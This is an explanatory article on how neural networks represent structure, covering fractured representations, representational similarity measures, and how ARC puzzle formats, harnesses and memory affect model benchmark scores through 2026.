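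Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representation fractured, because it handles one regularity in several disconnected pieces, and entangled, because things that should vary separately affect one another. They propose that ordinary training tends to produce such representations, perhaps in large models too.

The disorder is unlikely to come from seeing orderly features after a rotation, as happens with u₁ and u₂ for the discs. To test this, Kumar and colleagues also looked at other combinations of neurons and changed many weights at once in random directions. The Picbreeder skull still changed in meaningful ways, and the trained one still didn't.

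The comparison was also uneven because the trained network saw only one skull, and nothing in that picture shows that jaws open. The Picbreeder network came from a long series of choices by people who picked the images they found interesting, and symmetry appeared well before anything resembled a skull. Those choices provided an inductive bias that the pixels did not contain. Kumar and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Woolley and Stanley in which the same kind of evolution produced bloated networks when given a Picbreeder image as a fixed target. This suggests that the history mattered more than the difference between evolution and gradient descent. Kumar and colleagues consider it an open question whether training on many skulls would produce a unified representation.

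Kumar and colleagues' evidence on large models is mostly anecdotal. GPT-3 added up pencils, pens and erasers correctly in all three attempts, but got the same sum wrong three times when the objects were chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 did not make this mistake. In 2025, GPT-4o could draw a man with an extra thumb but not an ape with one. The model might have separate procedures for drawing human and ape hands, as they suggest, or it might just have been trained on far fewer images of ape hands. Studies of models' internals give firmer support. For example, a network trained on Othello moves tracked the board with many narrow rules, each covering a particular situation, rather than a few general ones.

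The hypothesis is hard to refute from a model's behaviour alone. When a newer model stops making a mistake, its representation may have become unified, or training may have just fixed one more case. Kumar and colleagues accept this and present their work as a position paper meant to start a discussion.

### Same features, different answers

The results of Huh and colleagues are compatible with those of Kumar and colleagues because the two groups measured different things. The neighbour score compares how two models arrange a set of examples. In the skull experiment, Kumar and colleagues examined how a network builds its output and what happens when someone changes its weights. Two large models could both group cars with cars and still do so through a patchwork of special cases.

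Neither measurement shows how a model will behave on new kinds of data. If two models recognise cows by the grass, they will agree closely about which photographs are alike, and both will fail when the grass is missing. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes a similar objection in philosophical terms. Measures based on how features vary together can't distinguish a feature that represents cows from one that represents whatever usually accompanies them, so someone relying on these measures may mistake a spurious correlation for a representation of cows.

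Models can even have identical features and behave differently, as the bird networks did before and after last-layer retraining. Huh and colleagues did find that language models whose representations were closer to those of vision models scored higher on tests of common sense and school arithmetic. But more capable models tend to score higher on most tests, and these were standard benchmarks rather than tests on deliberately shifted data.

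The skull experiment doesn't test the networks on new data. The training set contained every pixel of the picture, and both networks reproduce them correctly. Changing a weight shows how easily a network could be adapted, which may matter for later learning, but it doesn't test the network on an unfamiliar input. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes the difference in causal terms: two representations can be equivalent on observed data but differ after an intervention on the process that produces the data. Drawing both skulls on a finer grid, or beyond the edges of the original picture, would at least test the networks on coordinates they had not been trained on.

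The most direct evidence about behaviour comes from models that combine vision and language. Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) found in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* that no linear transformation aligns existing vision and language representations. They attribute this to the data, so they expect it to persist however large models become. They also predicted a failure to generalise and showed that the misalignment causes it. Models built from better-aligned parts had fewer of the known failures, but the predicted failure is the stronger result because better-aligned parts may also be better in other ways.

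## Grid puzzles given as text, images or programs

Each puzzle in the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which François Chollet introduced in 2019, typically shows two to six pairs of coloured grids. One rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle, grey objects turn green, red or blue depending on whether they cover two, three or four cells. These few examples give a solver fewer chances to find useful features than a network gets from training on millions of captioned pictures.

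The grids are at most 30 by 30 cells and use at most ten colours. People can often spot the rules quickly, since they rely on ideas such as objects, counting and simple geometry. Each puzzle has a different rule, so a solver can't learn one rule from thousands of examples. The original collection is now called ARC-AGI-1, and it has two harder successors.

### A bar that comes apart in text

To give a grid to a language model, researchers usually write each cell as a digit for its colour. Here is a green bar (3) on a black background (0):

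```
00000
00300
00300
00300
00000
```

The model receives the rows one after another. With a slash for each line break, the text is

00000/00300/00300/00300/00000

The green cells touch in the grid, but in the text they are at positions 9, 15 and 21. Turning the grid 90 degrees puts them at positions 14, 15 and 16. In the text of a grid w cells wide, a cell and the one below it are w + 1 places apart, or 31 places in the widest grids. The shift for "move one cell down" therefore depends on the grid's width, while the shift for "move one cell to the right" is always the same.

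The text contains everything needed to redraw the grid, but the information may be hard for a model to use in this form. Similarly, GPT-4 added numbers more accurately when they were written with commas.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs and the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus*, tested GPT-4 on 50 of the easiest puzzles. With the grids as text, it solved at most 13, and its written reasoning was correct for only three of those. They then took puzzles with clearly horizontal or vertical objects and made rotated versions, keeping the rule and the prompt the same. They also tried both versions with a list of objects in place of the digits. GPT-4 solved this many out of 50:

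| Type of puzzle | Digits, horizontal | Digits, vertical | Object list, horizontal | Object list, vertical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fill | 46 | 1 | 48 | 49 |
| Move | 12 | 0 | 21 | 20 |
| Pile | 32 | 0 | 42 | 37 |

A person would hardly notice the rotation, but GPT-4 lost nearly all its correct answers. Since only the orientation changed, the drop is strong evidence that the layout of the text caused the failures.

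### Lists of objects

The object lists came from ARGA, an older puzzle-solving program that divides a grid into objects before searching for a rule. With these lists, GPT-4 solved 23 of the 50 easy puzzles instead of 13, and it gave correct reasoning for 20 of the 23.

This comparison changed more than the format. ARGA has several hand-designed ways of dividing a grid, and Xu and colleagues used the one that ARGA selected as best for solving each puzzle. That choice can reveal part of the rule. For instance, if the rule moves whole multicoloured shapes, listing each shape as one object makes the rule much easier to find. ARGA could also already solve all 50 puzzles, so its objects were likely to suit them. And GPT-4 only had to write its answer in the same object format, without drawing the grid.

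On all 400 training puzzles, the object lists raised the number solved from 81 to 97. If the 50 easy puzzles are among the 400, as seems likely, they account for ten of the sixteen extra solutions, and the number solved among the other 350 rose only from 68 to 74.

GPT-4 had trouble even when the text kept each object together, as it does in the puzzles Xu and colleagues made with a single row of cells. When the rule was to move an object three cells, GPT-4 solved only 12 of 50 from the digits, compared with 49 from the object list. Perhaps the list also removed the need to count cells. But when the researchers added the relations between objects to the most successful list, the score on the 50 easy puzzles fell from 23 to 16.

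### Writing a program or producing the grid

Researchers can also change the form of the answer. A model can produce the output grid directly, or it can write a program that turns each example input grid into its output. A computer then runs the program on the new grid. Researchers call the first approach transduction and the second induction.

In *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained some models to write programs (induction) and others to produce grids (transduction), using the same training problems and neural architecture. The two kinds of model solved different puzzles. The models that wrote programs did better when a rule required exact computation or combined several concepts, while those that produced grids did better with fuzzier perceptual concepts. Together they came close to human performance on the original ARC.

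Exact rules suit programs partly because grids can be large. A 30 by 30 grid has 900 cells, and the answer counts only if all of them are right. If a model gets each cell right 99.9% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it gets only about 41% of such grids right. A correct program for mirroring a grid works on a grid of any size. But a rule such as "complete the pattern that looks damaged" may be awkward to program even if it is easy to see.

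A solver can also test a program before using it, and try another if it fails to turn the example inputs into the example outputs. A grid produced directly can't be checked this way, so any advantage for programs in a full system may come partly from the test rather than the representation. Li and colleagues trained on problems made from variations of Python programs that solve ARC puzzles, so each problem had a rule that could be programmed. This could favour induction, although real ARC puzzles may have the same property.

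*ARC Prize 2024* (2024), the technical report on that year's competition, reports that by the end of 2024 the best systems using only one of the two approaches each scored around 40%. All the top entries combined both approaches.

### The puzzles as pictures

Images keep vertical neighbours together, so they should help if the difficulty is that text separates them. *ARC Is a Vision Problem!* (2025) treats the puzzles as a computer vision task. Its method solved some very difficult puzzles but failed on others that people find simple.

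In one puzzle, blue lines extend across the grid and a red box turns blue, but the examples don't settle whether a line must go through the box or only touch it. The method's first guess followed one rule and its second guess the other. Representing the grid as an image didn't remove the need for an inductive bias, because both rules are equally visible.

Comparing a vision network of this kind with a language model can't isolate the effect of the picture, because the two also differ in architecture, size and training. An early test that changed the input for similar models gave the opposite result. Xu and colleagues gave their 50 puzzles as images to GPT-4V, the 2023 version of GPT-4 that accepted pictures, and it solved only two. That comparison was also flawed, because the researchers entered the prompts by hand and rebuilt each grid from the model's description in words. Still, images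 may be a bad format for a model that handles them poorly, even if they suit people or a specialised network.

Another option is to keep the sequence of cells but label each cell with its place in the grid, much as Abacus embeddings label each digit with its place in the number. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* did this in a small transformer trained from scratch on the puzzles. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a model that took this approach further. With only 75 million parameters, it solved about 76% of the public evaluation puzzles after a little over four hours of training and testing on one graphics card.

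Cognizant credits the two-dimensional layout for the score, but the model also learned from altered copies of the puzzles, predicted several tokens at once and ranked its candidate answers. The score doesn't show how much each of these contributed. On ARC-AGI-2, where the rules are harder, the same model solved only about 17%.

### Text, images and code together

The system in Johan Land's *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) works on each puzzle as text, as images and through code. A judge model then chooses among the answers by examining the reasoning behind them. The system scored 72.9%, compared with 54.2% for the best single model.

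The benchmark stayed the same, but Land's system added attempts and a judge as well as images and code. Extra attempts can help even if they all use the same text. If a model has a 50% chance of solving a puzzle on each independent try, it has an 87.5% chance of solving it at least once in three tries, and a perfect judge would then pick the right answer. Measuring what the images and code add would require comparing Land's system with a text-only system that has the same judge and uses the same amount of computation.

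Although offering several formats can help, Land also found that prescriptive prompts, which tell a model in detail how to proceed, made the results worse.

### From 3% to 95%

For a time, systems built around a model had a large advantage over models alone on ARC-AGI-2. In December 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 was the best commercial model verified by ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmarks. A system that the company Poetiq built around Gemini 3 Pro did much better, but it cost $30 a puzzle, compared with $2.20 for Claude Opus 4.5.

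| When | Model or system | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | o3 | 3.0% |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% |
| December 2025 | Poetiq's system with Gemini 3 Pro | 54% |
| June 2026 (publication) | Land's system | 72.9% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 95.0% |

The last figure comes from OpenAI's own table, and the Opus 5 score comes from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. A single model thus passed Land's result about a month after it was published.

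Smaller systems improved too. ARC Prize runs a competition that limits entrants' computing power. The 2025 winner scored 24.03% and relied heavily on synthetic training puzzles, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). A model designed around the puzzles' two-dimensional layout came second with 16.53%. In the 2026 competition, whose results came out on 4 December, four teams passed 85% and the winner reached 91.25%, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), an article on the technology site Paktechstan.

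Hand-built representations can still help. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger wrote a solver that uses no neural network and searches for short programs with the help of hand-designed pattern detectors. Alone, it solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Combined with the network that won in 2025, it scored 31.53% on the competition leaderboard.

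### What a harness does

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the single grid with a small game whose rules and goal the model has to discover by acting. The model only turns an input into an output, so it needs a program called a harness to play. The harness sends the model the state of the game, passes its chosen action back, and selects which information from earlier turns to include in the next input.

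ARC Prize tested Astra with two harnesses. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condenses long conversations instead of dropping them, using features that OpenAI designed for its models. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores for each level of reasoning effort:

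| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different levels of effort. The gap is 35.9 points when both figures come from maximum effort and 80.5 points when both come from low effort.

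The scores also measure more than whether Astra finished the games. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains the formula for each level:

score = (human actions / model's actions)², with a maximum of 1

A model that needs twice as many actions as the human baseline scores 25%, so forgetting what a button does can lower the score even if the model relearns it and wins. A score of 62.7% could mean that a model finished every level using about 26% more actions than the baseline, or that it finished fewer levels more efficiently.

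### How much of the gap is representation

Both harnesses used the same model and games, but they differed in the model's access to its own earlier work. The gap therefore doesn't come from a better way of drawing the grid. Most of this difference is more accurately called memory than representation, because the Standard harness drops whatever the model doesn't write down, whereas the object lists rearranged information that GPT-4 already had. It is still a difference in input encoding in a broad sense, since the history is part of the input at each turn.

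Preserved reasoning may not explain the whole gain. The Provider Adapter raised the score by 61.5 points even with reasoning effort set to none, when there should be little or no reasoning to preserve. Its handling of the conversation history probably matters a great deal. ARC Prize didn't publish results with each feature switched on separately, so the table doesn't show how much each one contributed.

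OpenAI had raised the issue in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol had an official score of 7.8%. With preserved reasoning and condensed history, it scored 38.3%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. The second score is almost five times the first, but OpenAI reported a tripling, so the two scores may not come from the same set of games.

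Chollet replied that general settings available to every customer are fair if testers report them, but that a harness built for the benchmark is not. A test with Duke University supports this distinction. With a handmade harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The harness contained knowledge useful for only one game. Condensing a conversation requires no knowledge of the game, and scores with the Provider Adapter were higher across the benchmark.

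Comparisons between models therefore have to use the same harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises reports, including its own, that compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. With the Standard harness for both, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement.

The December results show the same kind of gap for newer models. According to Faisal, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a provider adapter and 70.3% with the Standard harness, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% and 49.8%. Claude Fable 5.2 had the best Standard score, 81.2%.

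### Do models now find their own representation?

The notes that Astra wrote during the games are the most direct evidence that models create their own representations of puzzles. Astra turned pictures of the game into a compact code of objects, coordinates and planned steps. One note records the turn, the player's position and direction, and what the player is carrying. In 2023, Xu and colleagues needed a separate program to give GPT-4 a list of objects, whereas Astra made something similar for itself, in a notation suited to each game. Claude Opus 5 had also translated games into algebra without being asked, and wrote its own equations for reflections.

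ARC Prize also tried Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, where it could run code. For a maze game with guards, Astra first wrote a program to find paths, then added programs for combat and for predicting the guards' movements. The model chose whether to work with text or write a program, whereas researchers had made that choice for the models in the 2024 experiments.

This doesn't prove that the notation caused the success. A model that understands a game will probably write good notes about it, whether or not it needs them. The Standard harness also encourages note-taking, because it preserves only the notes. A more convincing test would be to replace Astra's notes with plain sentences containing the same facts and check whether the score falls.

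A model can also form the wrong representation of a game from its training data. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes ARC Prize's analysis of 160 games played by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, both of which scored below 1%. The models repeatedly mistook new games for old ones such as Tetris. GPT-5.5 took one game for Breakout, with a paddle, bricks and a ball, when the game was about combinations of keys. It then used its actions to test rules that didn't exist.

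Anthropic may have produced some of the later improvement by training Opus 5 on similar games. It developed the model after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, so it could have done this without using any of the test games. The Decoder calls this plausible, though Anthropic hasn't explained the gain. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor than it did on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of one game with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than the older model on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. These results are consistent with training on a particular kind of game, but they don't show what Anthropic trained on.

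The two explanations are compatible because they concern different parts of the system. Current models no longer seem to need a person to divide the grid into objects, at least in puzzles like these. They still depend on people for training data and for a harness that keeps the right parts of the history. That dependence may be shrinking, since GPT-6.2 Astra scored 7.6 points higher than GPT-6 Astra with the Standard harness. But researchers are still improving what they supply. The winning entry in the 2026 competition's paper track, by Alexis Fox and co-authors, gives a model the complete record of what it has seen and done and lets it search that record with code.
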